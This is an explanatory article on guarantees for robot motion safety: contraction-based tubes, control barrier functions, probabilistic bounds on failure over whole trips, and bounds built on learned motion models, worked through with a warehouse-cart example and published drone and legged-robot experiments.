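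Simpler feedback, such as a standard tracking controller, can also provide contraction over large regions for arms, drones and road vehicles, according to *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). But the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) notes that finding a metric for a new robot can be hard. In *Robust Feedback Motion Planning via Contraction Theory*, Singh, Landry and colleagues (2019) call the computation "daunting" because the condition has to hold at infinitely many states. Their method reduces this to a finite problem, but it needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

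### Planning with a tube

Once an engineer has a tube, making a safe plan is fairly simple. For the cart, it takes four steps:

1. Compute the radius, here 10 cm.
2. Enlarge every obstacle by that radius. The racks now leave 20 cm on each side of the centre line instead of 30.
3. Plan a nominal trajectory that avoids the enlarged obstacles. If a pallet sticks out 25 cm from the left rack, the path has to move 5 cm to the right.
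4. Track that trajectory with the feedback from which the radius was derived.

The planner must also leave some motor power unused for the feedback. At the edge of the tube, the feedback needs 1 cm of sideways movement per step. If the motors can deliver 3 cm, the nominal trajectory may use only 2 cm. For their simulated drone, Singh and colleagues reserved thrust equal to 13% of the drone's weight for corrections.

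The planner can be any standard program. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) presents tubes as an addition to existing planners. The main methods differ in how they obtain the tube and which trajectories it covers.

Tube model predictive control grew out of ordinary model predictive control, in which the computer plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part and plans again. Replanning also corrects errors, and is often enough. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes successful experiments in which a real robot relied on a well-tuned distance to obstacles, but warns that a second disturbance can hit before the robot has recovered from the first. Tube model predictive control therefore adds separate feedback and plans with the obstacles enlarged.

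Engineers have well-established ways to compute the tube for linear motion. When the motion is nonlinear, many methods treat the nonlinear part as an additional disturbance, which makes the tube wider and the corrections larger. Singh and Majumdar compared their contraction-based controller with one of these methods on a small mathematical example where commands could not exceed 2. The older method reserved 0.85 for corrections, which left too little for the planner to find a plan from the chosen starting point. The contraction-based controller needed 0.207.

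In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) do most of the computation in advance. They choose a finite set of manoeuvres and compute a tube for each one, which they call a funnel. A computer verifies each funnel by rewriting certain polynomials as sums of squares, which proves that they are never negative. During operation, the robot chains manoeuvres so that the end of each funnel fits inside the start of the next, and it skips any funnel that touches an obstacle.

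Funnels can change which manoeuvre looks safest. In one of Majumdar and Tedrake's examples, an aircraft in a forest can either roll sharply to pass well clear of the trees or fly straight and pass close to them. Flying straight may be safer despite the smaller gap, because wind can push the aircraft much further off course during a roll. Majumdar and Tedrake tested their method on a small fixed-wing aeroplane that avoided obstacles indoors at about 12 miles per hour.

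A library may not contain a suitable manoeuvre. Singh and Majumdar argue that a fixed set would probably offer no way through the tight gaps in their simulated obstacle course. Their contraction-based tube has the same size everywhere and fits around any trajectory the robot can follow, including one it has just planned. But the tube's radius must be large enough for the worst state in the whole verified region, while a funnel only has to cover the neighbourhood of one manoeuvre.

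FaSTrack, short for "fast and safe tracking", also covers every trajectory its planner can produce. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) describes it as computing a tracking-error bound by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The planner uses a simple model, such as a point that moves at limited speed, while a detailed model describes the real robot. The computation is a pursuit game that chooses the point's motion and the wind to widen the gap between the point and the robot, and the robot's controls to narrow it. The planner enlarges the obstacles by the largest gap that can occur when the robot pursues the point as well as possible. The method doesn't need a contraction metric, but it needs a Hamilton-Jacobi grid, which limits the number of variables.

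Some engineers estimate the tube by simulation instead. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) does this for an insect-sized flying robot by simulating its flight under many random disturbances. Such a tube may be very useful in practice, but a finite number of simulations cannot prove that the error stays inside it for every disturbance sequence within the bound.

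### Two experiments with drones

Singh and colleagues tested a tube on a real quadrotor. The disturbance was air resistance, which their model left out. They flew calibration routes to measure how drag depends on speed, then planned a loop through gates and between poles. At the planned top speed of 1.9 m/s, they expected a drag of up to 0.59 m/s², which gave a tube radius of 52 cm. The planner added 27 cm for the size of the drone.

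The drone flew the same loop three times, faster each time. The bound for each lap was calculated in advance from the drag expected at that speed.

| | Lap 1 | Lap 2 | Lap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 1.9 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 3.8 m/s |
| Bound on position error | 52 cm | 68 cm | 101 cm |
| Largest position error | 25 cm | 30 cm | 39 cm |

The error stayed within the bound on every lap and the drone never hit anything. But only the first lap had a collision guarantee, because the tubes on the second and third laps were wider and overlapped obstacles. On those laps, the drone avoided collisions because its actual errors were less than half the bound.

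Position errors alone can't show whether the bounds are too cautious, because the bounds also cover velocity, tilt and thrust. Measured over the whole state, the errors on the second and third laps exceeded the bound calculated for the first lap. Singh and colleagues also simulated 100 trajectories under 24 wind patterns at each of several strengths. The worst whole-state errors came within 2 to 30% of the bound. At every strength, they exceeded the bound for wind weaker by 0.05 m/s², so there was little margin for underestimating the wind.

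A software shortcut also let the error exceed its bound. The proof requires the controller to compute the shortest path between the actual and nominal states at every instant. To save computing time on the drone, Singh and colleagues replaced that path with a straight line. In about 41 hours of simulated flight, the whole-state error exceeded its bound for seven seconds in total. The position error never did, so the shortcut was reasonable, but the theorem no longer strictly applied to the simplified controller.

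D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, worked with a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. A neural network supplied both the feedback and the contraction metric, and nobody had proved that the metric was valid everywhere. They therefore simulated 20 flights, with disturbances modelled on those seen in trial flights, and used the results to calculate a region around the planned path that should contain the drone with at least 90% probability at any given moment. The calculation accounts for both the disturbances and any failure of the network to contract.

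The drone then flew through a cluttered arena 15 times, for 7.5 seconds each time, and never left the region. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since a drone that left the region on one flight in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of staying inside on all 15. There is more data from a simulated car, which was run 200 times with each of two kinds of noise. The share of runs with the car in a forbidden position at any one moment never exceeded 1.5%, against an allowed 10%. With a standard method that treats the noise as a bell curve and the motion as linear, the share reached 10% for one kind of noise and 20.5% for the other.

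Both drones flew indoors, where motion-capture cameras tracked their positions. Singh and colleagues state that their proof assumes full knowledge of the state and perfect detection of nearby obstacles. The cameras largely satisfied the first assumption, but a cart that relies on its own sensors does not have them.

### Control barrier functions

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* notes that contraction typically deals with stability and not with explicit limits on the state. Tube methods therefore rely on a planner to supply a path that avoids obstacles, and they build the tube around that path. A control barrier function enforces the limits directly by restricting how fast its value h may fall as the robot nears the edge of the safe set.

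To turn this into a test of each command, write the robot's motion in continuous time as ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u, where a(x) is how the state changes without a command and B(x)u is the effect of the command u. The condition is then

∇h(x) · (a(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command u. For the cart, let h be the distance in centimetres to the nearer rack, and let α(h) be 2h per second. The cart may then approach the rack at up to 60 cm/s when it is 30 cm away, at up to 10 cm/s when it is 5 cm away, and not at all when it is at the rack.

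If the main controller proposes the command u_des, the safety filter solves

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over all commands u that satisfy the condition

Suppose the controller commands the cart to approach the rack at 30 cm/s. At a distance of 20 cm the filter permits this, because the limit there is 40 cm/s. At 5 cm it reduces the speed to 10 cm/s. A small computer can do this calculation at every step.

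The condition leaves out the disturbance. A slip of 1 cm per step is 10 cm/s, and if it always pushes the cart towards the rack, a filter without a margin can let the cart end up 5 cm past the edge of the safe set. To prevent this, the engineer adds 10 cm/s to the right side of the inequality. The cart must then stop approaching at 5 cm and be able to back away at 10 cm/s when it is right next to the rack. This works only if the maximum slip is known. With unbounded random noise, a barrier function can only limit the probability of a collision.

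According to Cosner's *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (2025), the standard theory assumes that the model and the state are perfectly known and that the safety requirement is compatible with the way the robot moves. Cosner warns that these assumptions rarely hold in real settings and that breaking them can lead to "false confidence and catastrophic safety failures". He develops versions of the theory with margins for bounded errors in the model and the measurements, but finds that they often make robots very cautious.

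A barrier function's compatibility with what the machine can physically do is easy to overlook. The calculation for the cart assumes the computer can set its speed instantly, but real motors and brakes change speed gradually. At 60 cm/s, the cart must decelerate at 0.6 m/s² or more to stop within 30 cm. If the floor allows only 0.5 m/s², it needs 36 cm, so the filter will have approved a speed from which no later command can stop the cart in time. A valid barrier function for this cart has to include its speed and how hard it can brake, as well as distance.

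### When the floor is wet

Suppose someone mops the aisle and the worst-case slip rises from 1 to 5 cm per step. With L still at 0.9, the radius of the tube becomes 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 cm, which is more than the 30 cm available in the aisle. As with the spilled oil, the original proof is still correct, but its assumption about the floor no longer holds.

From the centre line, the worst sequence of slips pushes the cart in the wet aisle past the 30 cm limit in nine steps. Without feedback, it would reach the limit in six. The feedback that kept the cart safe indefinitely in the dry aisle therefore gains it about 0.3 seconds in the wet one. Random slips do less harm: with a spread of 5 cm per step, the spread of the offset settles at 11.5 cm, so the cart would usually stay clear of the racks but would no longer have a worst-case guarantee.

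The engineer could assume slips of 5 cm from the start. The planner would then enlarge each rack by 50 cm and find no path through the aisle, so the cart would stay outside, safe but unable to do its job. The same problem has appeared in published tests. In a simulation in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023), one controller's tube was so wide that the planner found no route to the goal, although a controller optimized for a narrow tube got there. *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) describes a numerical test that used model errors measured on a real seven-jointed Franka arm. A tube of fixed size restricted the arm so much that the controller could not run.

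Stronger feedback would shrink the wet tube, but the wheels may not have enough grip to provide it. If the cart corrected a fifth of its offset at each step, L would be 0.8 and the tube would shrink to 25 cm, which fits. At the edge of that tube, the wheels would have to move the cart back by 5 cm per step on a floor that has just become slippery.

Motor limits matter even on a dry floor. In the Hamilton-Jacobi example, the cart could steer back by only 0.4 cm per step, so feedback that removes a tenth of the offset works as designed only within 4 cm of the centre line. Further out, the worst slip adds 1 cm per step while the motors remove only 0.4 cm. No finite tube can therefore contain the cart's error, which is why its horizon was limited to nearly 50 steps. Berrueta and colleagues construct a system with a more abrupt limit, in which the natural drift gets stronger further from the centre.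 Some permitted command can hold the system in place inside a certain boundary, but outside it the drift overpowers every permitted command.

Delay limits how strong the feedback can be. If the cart's position readings are half a second old, correcting a tenth of the offset per step still works, and the tube widens only from 10 cm to just under 12 cm. Correcting three tenths makes the cart swing from side to side, farther each time, because it keeps responding to offsets it has already corrected. On the wet floor no feedback can help, because six slips of 5 cm use up the entire clearance before the first correction arrives. Delay can also defeat the barrier function. At 30 cm from the rack it permits 60 cm/s, and at that speed the cart reaches the rack in half a second, while the computer is still using the reading from 30 cm away.

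Contact breaks the assumption that nearby states stay close. Suppose two copies of the cart are 1 mm apart, and one just clears the corner of a pallet while the other catches it and stops. One step later they are 10 cm apart, so L for that step is about 100. Airflow near a surface can also disturb a robot before it touches anything. Singh and colleagues saw their drone's error rise as it passed close to a box, where the downwash from its propellers struck the surface.

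Finally, a contraction proof covers only the region of states in which someone has verified it. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves contraction for a simulated drone with ten state variables. The verified region allows roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees and thrust between two thirds and four thirds of the value needed to hover. The quadrotor flown by Singh and colleagues banked at 39 degrees on its fastest lap, which is outside that region but within the 60 degrees that their own metric covered.

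Berrueta and colleagues argue that such guarantees are weakest where robots most need them, such as at the limit of tyre grip, during contact or on poor surfaces, because models are least accurate there and data are scarce. They propose proving contraction only for a trusted recovery behaviour, and report that it repeatedly brought a full-size racing car back from the limits of its grip in the rain. Their proof allows for disturbances and model errors, but someone still has to supply a valid bound on their size on a wet track.

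## How the chance of failure adds up over time

Suppose the aisle is dry and the cart corrects a tenth of its offset at every step. Random slips of 1 cm per step then give its offset a spread of 2.3 cm. But a warehouse manager wants to know how likely the cart is to hit a rack during a shift. To find out, an engineer has to work out how likely a large error is at a single moment, and then how that risk builds up over a whole trip.

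### From a spread to a probability

The simplest way to turn an average into a probability is Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, it can exceed ten times its average at most a tenth of the time, because otherwise the large values alone would raise the average. In 2024, Liu and colleagues applied this to the squared error. Since Ψ bounds the average squared error along one axis, a state with n variables has an average squared error of at most nΨ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

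error(t) ≤ √(nΨ(t)/δ)

Suppose the cart's state is its offsets along and across the aisle, so n is 2, and the feedback acts on both. Ψ then settles at 5.3 cm². For a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the radius is 3.2 m, more than ten times the clearance. Reducing the failure probability by a factor of 100 makes the radius ten times larger.

For noise with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, Liu and colleagues proved a much smaller radius:

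error(t) ≤ √(Ψ(t) · (ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ)))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε₁ and ε₂ depend on a number ε between 0 and 1 that the engineer may choose. In the version that Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, ε₁ is log(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ is 2/ε². Choosing ε = 0.9 gives 2.05 and 2.47, and the cart's radius becomes 12 cm. (The constants in the 2024 paper are looser and give about 14 cm at best.)

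The table shows the cart's radius for several failure probabilities. The last column gives the exact radius when the slips along each axis follow independent bell curves.

| Failure probability δ | Markov's inequality | Liu and colleagues | Exact, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10 cm | 7 cm | 5 cm |
| 10⁻² | 32 cm | 9 cm | 7 cm |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 m | 12 cm | 10 cm |
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 m | 14 cm | 12 cm |
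| 10⁻⁹ | 1 km | 17 cm | 15 cm |

The choice of method hardly matters at a failure probability of one in ten, but at one in a billion it determines whether the cart can use the aisle at all. Markov's inequality gives a larger radius, but that radius depends only on the average squared error, so unlike the smaller one, it remains valid if the cart occasionally slips much further than a bell curve would predict.

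Liu and colleagues' formula can also bound the probability of an error of a given size. For an error of at least 30 cm at any one moment, it gives a probability below 10⁻²⁹, while Markov's inequality gives a limit of 1.2%. With a bound as small as 10⁻²⁹, the main risk is that the assumption about the noise is wrong.

### Why large errors stay rare

The smaller radius was already known for linear motion, where the error is a weighted sum of independent slips. Such a sum has thin tails if the slips do. The standard proof uses the moment generating function, the average of e^(λz) for an error z and a positive number λ. Because e^(λz) is very large when z is large, a modest average means that large errors must be very rare.

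Nonlinear motion causes a difficulty because the average error may no longer be zero. For example, random heading errors shorten the cart's average forward movement, so on average it lags behind its nominal position. The exponential of the error in the backward direction can then have a large average even if the size of the error is limited.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the exponential over every direction in which the error could point. They call the result the averaged moment generating function. On a line there are only two directions, so the function inside the average is (e^(λz) + e^(−λz))/2. In any number of dimensions its value depends only on the length of the error and grows with that length. For L = 1, the proof then runs as follows:

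1. The motion never lengthens the error, so it never raises the function.
2. An independent slip multiplies the function's average by at most e^(λ²σ²/2), whatever the error was before.
3. The function equals 1 when the error is zero, so after t steps its average is at most e^(λ²σ²t/2). Since σ²t is Ψ(t), this is e^(λ²Ψ/2).
4. For an error of length r, the function is at least (1 − ε²)^(n/2) · e^(ελr). Applying Markov's inequality to the function, instead of to the squared error, gives

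P(error > r) ≤ (1 − ε²)^(−n/2) · e^(λ²Ψ/2 − ελr)

The right side is smallest when λ = εr/Ψ, where it equals (1 − ε²)^(−n/2) · e^(−ε²r²/(2Ψ)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives the formula above. If L is not 1, dividing the error at step t by L^t reduces the problem to the case L = 1, with rescaled slips.

The bound is tight in that no other formula can grow more slowly with n or 1/δ under the same assumptions. This is because linear motion satisfies all the assumptions, Ψ can then equal the exact variance, and a bell curve has tails this thick. The constants can still improve, as the gap of about 2 cm in the table suggests.

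By comparison, an engineer who treats the largest likely slip as a worst case has to allow for slips of up to 6.2 cm over 100 steps with δ = 10⁻⁴. Dividing by 1 − L gives a tube of 62 cm, which doesn't fit in the aisle. Its advantage over the 12 cm radius is that it covers all 100 steps together.

### One moment or the whole trip

The 12 cm radius applies to any one moment chosen in advance. If 10,000 carts set off, on average at most one will be outside the radius at step 500, and at most one at step 501. But it may be a different cart each time, so many more than one may leave the radius at some point during the trip.

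The union bound states that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances of failure at each step. If the chance of being in a forbidden position is at most 10⁻⁶ at each step, and the cart takes ten steps per second, an hour contains 36,000 steps and the chance of at least one failure is at most 3.6%. After a million steps, or about 28 hours, the sum reaches 100% and the bound no longer limits the risk.

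Adding the probabilities for each step gives a valid upper bound however the steps depend on one another, but it can overcount badly. A cart that is off course at one step will probably still be off course at the next. If it typically stays off course for ten steps, each excursion is counted about ten times in the hourly figure of 3.6%.

A stronger assumption gives a slightly better bound. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, a cart that is still safe fails at the next step with probability at most δ. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) multiply the chances of surviving each step, so the chance of surviving H steps is at least (1 − δ)^H. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and a million steps, this bound is about 37%. It stays above zero however many steps the cart takes, but most people would consider a 37% guarantee too weak for a vehicle they had to ride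 in.

To keep the failure probability for a whole hour below 10⁻⁴, the engineer needs to keep it to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per step. The cart's radius then grows only from 12 to 17 cm with the logarithmic formula, but would grow to about 600 m with Markov's inequality.

### Betting against the robot

Another method directly bounds the risk of the whole trip. The K-step exit probability is the chance that a robot leaves the safe set at least once within K steps. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues bound this probability with a supermartingale in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023). A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average next value is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if every game is fair or unfavourable.

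If such a quantity is never negative and starts at W₀, Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever exceeds λ to W₀/λ. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were higher, stopping at £100 would earn a profit on average, which such games don't allow.

Suppose the cart without feedback makes a trip of 100 steps, and y is its offset from the centre line in centimetres. Each slip raises the average of y² by 1, while the number of steps left falls by 1. The sum of y² and the number of steps left is therefore a supermartingale, and it starts at 100. The cart leaves the aisle only if y² exceeds 900. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this happens during the trip is at most 100/900, or about 11%.

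Markov's inequality also gives 11%, but only for the cart's position at step 100. Adding up its results for all 100 steps gives more than 100%. Ville's inequality keeps the bound at 11% for the whole trip because it doesn't add up a separate risk for each step.

The argument also works with other functions of y. Replacing y² with (e^(λy) + e^(−λy))/2, and adjusting for the steps left in the same way, lowers the limit from 11% to 2.2% if the slips have thin tails. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) traces the method to Kushner's work in the 1960s and reports that later researchers mostly used linear functions of h. The paper allows any function that is never negative, decreases as h rises and doesn't grow on average. A well-chosen function gives a smaller exit probability and can also handle infinitely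 large safe sets, such as all the space outside an obstacle.

### A tube for the whole trajectory

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues combined the martingale argument with the averaged moment generating function. They work in continuous time, where an engineer can't add up the chance of failure at each instant because there are infinitely many instants. They also let the strength of contraction change during the trip, as it does when an aircraft goes from hovering to fast flight.

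Let c(t) be the contraction rate, which is negative when the system contracts, and let C(t) be its integral from the start of the trip. Noise that enters at time τ has changed in size by a factor of at most e^(C(t) − C(τ)) by time t. The counterpart of Ψ is therefore

V(t) = ∫₀ᵗ σ(τ)² · e^(2(C(t) − C(τ))) dτ

where σ(τ) is the largest spread of the noise, measured with the contraction metric in use at that moment. The radius at a single time is √(V(t) · (ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ))), as before.

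Their first bound for the whole trajectory takes the single-time radius at the end of the trip and scales it backwards by e^(C(t) − C(T)), where T is the length of the trip. This works well when C stays near zero, but with strong feedback the radius is far too large near the start. For a continuous-time version of the cart on a ten-second trip, the radius is 12 cm at the end and 4.5 km at the beginning, when the cart has barely moved.

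Liu and colleagues fix this by dividing the trip into short pieces. They use the single-time bound at the start of each piece and the whole-trajectory bound for the noise that enters during it, then split the failure probability among all these bounds. The backward scaling then covers only a fraction of a second. If each piece lasts 0.01 seconds, the cart's tube is about 18 cm for the whole ten seconds.

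They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in a vertical plane. It had to reach a circular goal within 2.5 seconds without touching a box or either of two round obstacles. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the largest radius of the tube in the plane of flight was 0.54 in the simulation's units of length. An older method, based on the average squared error, gave a radius of more than 10. The planner enlarged the obstacles and shrank the goal by 0.54, then found a path, and none of 10,000 simulated flights hit anything.

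The flights are consistent with the promised 99.99%, although an aircraft that crashed on average once in 10,000 flights would have a 37% chance of completing them all. The contraction rate is a bigger concern because Liu and colleagues estimated it by sampling, yet describe the result as a formal guarantee. The theorem requires contraction at least that strong along every trajectory, and a finite sample can miss the states where it is weakest. If contraction is weaker there than estimated, 0.54 may be too small.

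### Barrier functions with random noise

Cosner and colleagues adapt control barrier functions to random noise by limiting how fast the safety margin h may shrink on average. At each step, the filter must choose a command for which the average of the next h is at least a · h, where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h can never exceed some value B, Ville's inequality gives

P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − a^K · h(x(0))/B

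The limit on the chance of failure rises quickly. With a = 0.99, it reaches 63% over 100 steps, even for a robot that starts with the largest possible margin. Cosner and colleagues found the limit "quite conservative" compared with the observed failure rate in one of their simulations, where a controller tried to push a point mass into the wall of a square.

Ordinary filters check h at the average next position, but the condition depends on the average of h. Suppose the cart's margin is h = 900 − y² and a command would bring the cart exactly to the centre line on average. The filter calculates h = 900, but the slip has a variance of 1 cm², so the average of h is 899. Noise always lowers the average of a margin that curves downward like this one, and a filter that ignores the loss will approve commands that break the condition. Cosner and colleagues subtract a correction based on the curvature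 of h and the variance of the noise.

The correction was tested on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a path 7 m long and 1 m wide. The noise was estimated from 15 minutes of simulated walking. In 50 runs with each of three controllers, the robot left the path least often, and by the smallest distance, when it used the corrected filter. It did worst with no filter.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, sharpen the exit probability with Freedman's inequality. It uses two facts about the noise: the variance it adds to h in each step, and the largest amount b by which h can fall below its average in one step. If h doesn't shrink on average, starts at m and accumulates a total variance v over the trip, then

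P(exit) ≤ (v/(mb + v))^((mb + v)/b²) · e^(m/b)

Suppose the cart without feedback slips exactly 1 cm left or right at every step. For each rack, m is 30, b is 1 and v is 100 after 100 steps. The formula gives 1.6% per rack, or 3.3% for both. The bound from y² was 11%, and the true value is below 1%. The exponential function gave 2.2%, but using it requires knowing how thin the tails are. Freedman's inequality requires only the variance and the largest drop, and it can give a much tighter bound when large slips are possible but rare.

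The new formula also needs no upper limit on h, so an engineer can use the plain distance to an obstacle. Cosner and colleagues did this for a simulated two-legged robot walking around a round obstacle, and compared the formula with 5,000 simulated walks. They also tested it on a one-variable system with a = 0.99 and disturbances of at most 1. Over an unlimited time, a worst-case analysis of that system can show only that h never falls below −100. For runs of up to 400 steps, the new formula gave upper bounds on the probability of much smaller violations. These bounds held for all three kinds of noise they tried, though they were well above the failure rates in the simulations.

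Mestres and colleagues put the condition on a probability instead of an average. Their filter must choose a command for which the next h is at least a · h with probability at least 1 − δ. One of their checks needs only the mean and variance of the change in h, but the mean must exceed the requirement by √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, which is three for δ = 0.1 and a thousand for δ = 10⁻⁶. Other checks use recorded disturbances, for example by requiring the command to satisfy the condition for every disturbance in the sample.

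In the corridor simulation by Mestres and colleagues, the allowed chance of failure at each step, δ, was 0.1, and a run lasted 20 steps. The guaranteed chance of staying safe for a whole run was therefore only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The filters did much better than that over 400 runs, but the better result was not guaranteed. When a filter relies on recorded disturbances, the sample may also be misleading. The researchers allowed a 1% chance of this at each step, which adds up to 20% over 20 steps.

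The stricter filters had fewer failures but ran out of permitted commands sooner. The filter that used only the mean could not find a permitted command once the spread of the disturbance reached 3 cm per step. The filter that checked 113 recorded disturbances found commands until the spread reached 21 cm. A filter based on the martingale method found them until 25 cm, but it failed more often than the 20-step guarantee allowed.

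Mestres and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot, a Unitree GO2, on a course 3 m long and 1 m wide. A ramp covered in slippery plates sloped to one side and pushed the robot off course. An ordinary barrier-function filter, which assumed no disturbance, repeatedly let the robot leave the safe set. A filter that used disturbances recorded over 5,000 steps kept it inside on four of five runs. Five runs are too few to confirm a probability, and the disturbances were recorded on the same ramp. Still, the runs show the value of measuring the disturbance, since the slope pushed steadily in one direction and the ordinary filter couldn't allow for that.

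### Why a long enough trip always fails

All these guarantees cover only a finite number of steps. If the noise is unbounded, a robot that has to stay in a bounded set will eventually leave it, whatever its controller does. At every step, the chance of a disturbance large enough to push the robot out, wherever it is in the set, is at least some p > 0. The probability of staying in the set for k steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

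Cosner and colleagues give an example in which the controller can freely choose the robot's average next position. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot must stay within 1 of the origin. The best choice is always to aim for the origin, but the robot still lands outside this range 32% of the time. Its chance of staying within range for ten steps in a row is about 2%.

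How much this matters depends on the size of the slips. On the dry floor, with slips of 1 cm and feedback, the cart would wear out long before a bell curve produced a sequence of slips that made it crash. On the wet floor, with a spread of 5 cm per step, most carts would hit a rack within a minute. Real carts also have a limit on how far they can slip. At 1 m/s a cart covers 10 cm in a step, so it can't slip 60 cm sideways in that time. Exit is certain only because the bell curve puts no limit on the slips. An engineer who can prove a small enough limit can go back to the worst-case tube, which has no time limit.

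The argument also requires a bounded safe set. A drone that flies away from a single tree faces a smaller risk at each step than at the one before, and the sum of those risks may stay well below 1 forever.

### Spending the same allowance twice

Most robots replan as they go, and this can hide accumulated risk. Axelrod and colleagues describe a robot that may only follow plans with a collision probability of at most 0.3. Its first plan meets that limit, with most of the risk at the first obstacle. Once the robot has safely passed that obstacle, its calculations no longer include the risk it took there. It then switches to a more dangerous route past the remaining obstacles, again with a risk just under 0.3. Both plans are within the limit, but a robot that behaves this way has about a 51% chance of colliding (1 − 0.7²).

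When a robot replans often, a strict limit on the risk of each plan can still allow a high overall risk. Suppose the cart makes a new plan every second and allows each one a 0.001 chance of collision. If it incurs that full risk before making the next plan, its chance of a collision within an hour is 97%.

Averaging over what the robot might observe creates another loophole. In a second example, a robot flips a coin. On heads it takes a path with 1.5 times the permitted risk, and on tails a path with half the permitted risk. The average risk equals the permitted limit, but whenever the coin shows heads, the robot knowingly takes a path that exceeds it. Policy safety, as Axelrod and colleagues call it, closes this loophole by requiring the limit to hold for every sequence of observations.

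Because policy safety is hard to check while a robot is running, they also define a stricter requirement, absolute safety. Let p(τ) be the risk of collision per unit of time at time τ, given what the robot knows by then. If ε now stands for the total risk allowed, the following must hold at every time t:

∫₀ᵗ p(τ) dτ + ∫ₜ^∞ E[p(τ)] dτ ≤ ε

The first integral is the risk already taken, and the second is the expected risk of the rest of the plan. The risk from a danger still counts toward the limit after the robot has survived it. In the example with the limit of 0.3, a robot that had taken a risk of 0.25 at the first obstacle could accept only another 0.05 for the rest of its route.

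Axelrod and colleagues prove that absolute safety implies policy safety. The reverse need not hold, because policy safety lets a robot set off without a complete safe plan if it is certain to learn what it needs on the way. For example, a cart could drive towards a junction without knowing which branch is clear, provided that it will definitely find out in time. Absolute safety requires the cart to have a safe option already, such as stopping before the junction. If the robot might stop receiving new information at any moment, the two requirements are equivalent.

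New information can still help. In one simulation, a robot got a better view of an obstacle halfway along its route, which narrowed down where the obstacle might be. The robot could then switch to a shorter path without exceeding its total allowed chance of failure.

To calculate the future risk, Axelrod and colleagues enclose each stationary obstacle in a region that contains it with high probability, then add up the chances that each obstacle extends beyond its region. The total doesn't depend on the length of the robot's path or the number of steps. A rack's position is uncertain but doesn't change between steps, so a slow cart runs no more risk from this error than a fast one on the same path. Adding a separate risk for every step would count the same error repeatedly.

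Slips are different because each step brings a new one. If they cause a 10⁻⁶ risk of failure per step and the lifetime allowance is 1%, the cart reaches that allowance in 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes. The engineer then has to reduce the risk per step, or state the allowance per trip or per hour and accept that the total risk will grow while the cart is in service.

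## Bounds that rest on learned models and cameras

The tubes and failure probabilities so far required someone to supply a motion model and a limit on the slips. Many robots instead learn their motion model from recorded data, because nobody can write accurate equations for worn tyres or a flexible arm. The difference between the true motion f and the learned model g pushes the robot off its predicted path at every step, so it acts as a disturbance. If an engineer can prove that this difference never exceeds some number ε, ε can replace w̄ in the earlier formulas. With the cart's usual feedback (L = 0.9), a model error of up to 0.5 cm per step gives a tube with a radius of 5 cm.

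An engineer can measure the model's error at the states in the data, but the robot will also visit other states. A Gaussian process covers those states by assuming that the true motion is smooth. A Lipschitz bound lets the error grow with distance from the data. Conformal prediction uses the trained model's errors on trips left out of its training data.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process fits a curve to measurements and attaches a standard deviation to every prediction. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how far the cart slips sideways per step at different speeds. A function called the kernel sets how closely the slips at two speeds should resemble each other. A common choice is

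k(v, v′) = exp(−(v − v′)²/(2ℓ²))

where ℓ is a length scale, here 0.5 m/s. After one exact measurement at speed v′, the standard deviation at speed v is √(1 − k(v, v′)²). It is zero at the measured speed and approaches 1 far away from it.

To get a guarantee, the engineer also needs a smoothness norm, a number that is large for functions that take large values or vary rapidly. If the true slip function has a norm of at most B, and the measurements are exact, then at every speed

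|true slip − predicted slip| ≤ B · standard deviation

With B = 1 cm and one measurement at 1 m/s, the prediction is accurate to within 0.38 cm at 1.2 m/s, but only to within 0.99 cm at 2 m/s. Far from the data, the error bound is B, so the measurement no longer helps.

Noisy measurements make the band wider. One widely used version replaces B with

B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

where R limits the noise and γ, the information gain, measures how much the data could reveal about the function. The band then holds with probability at least 1 − δ at all speeds at once. An engineer therefore spends δ only once, however long the trip lasts.

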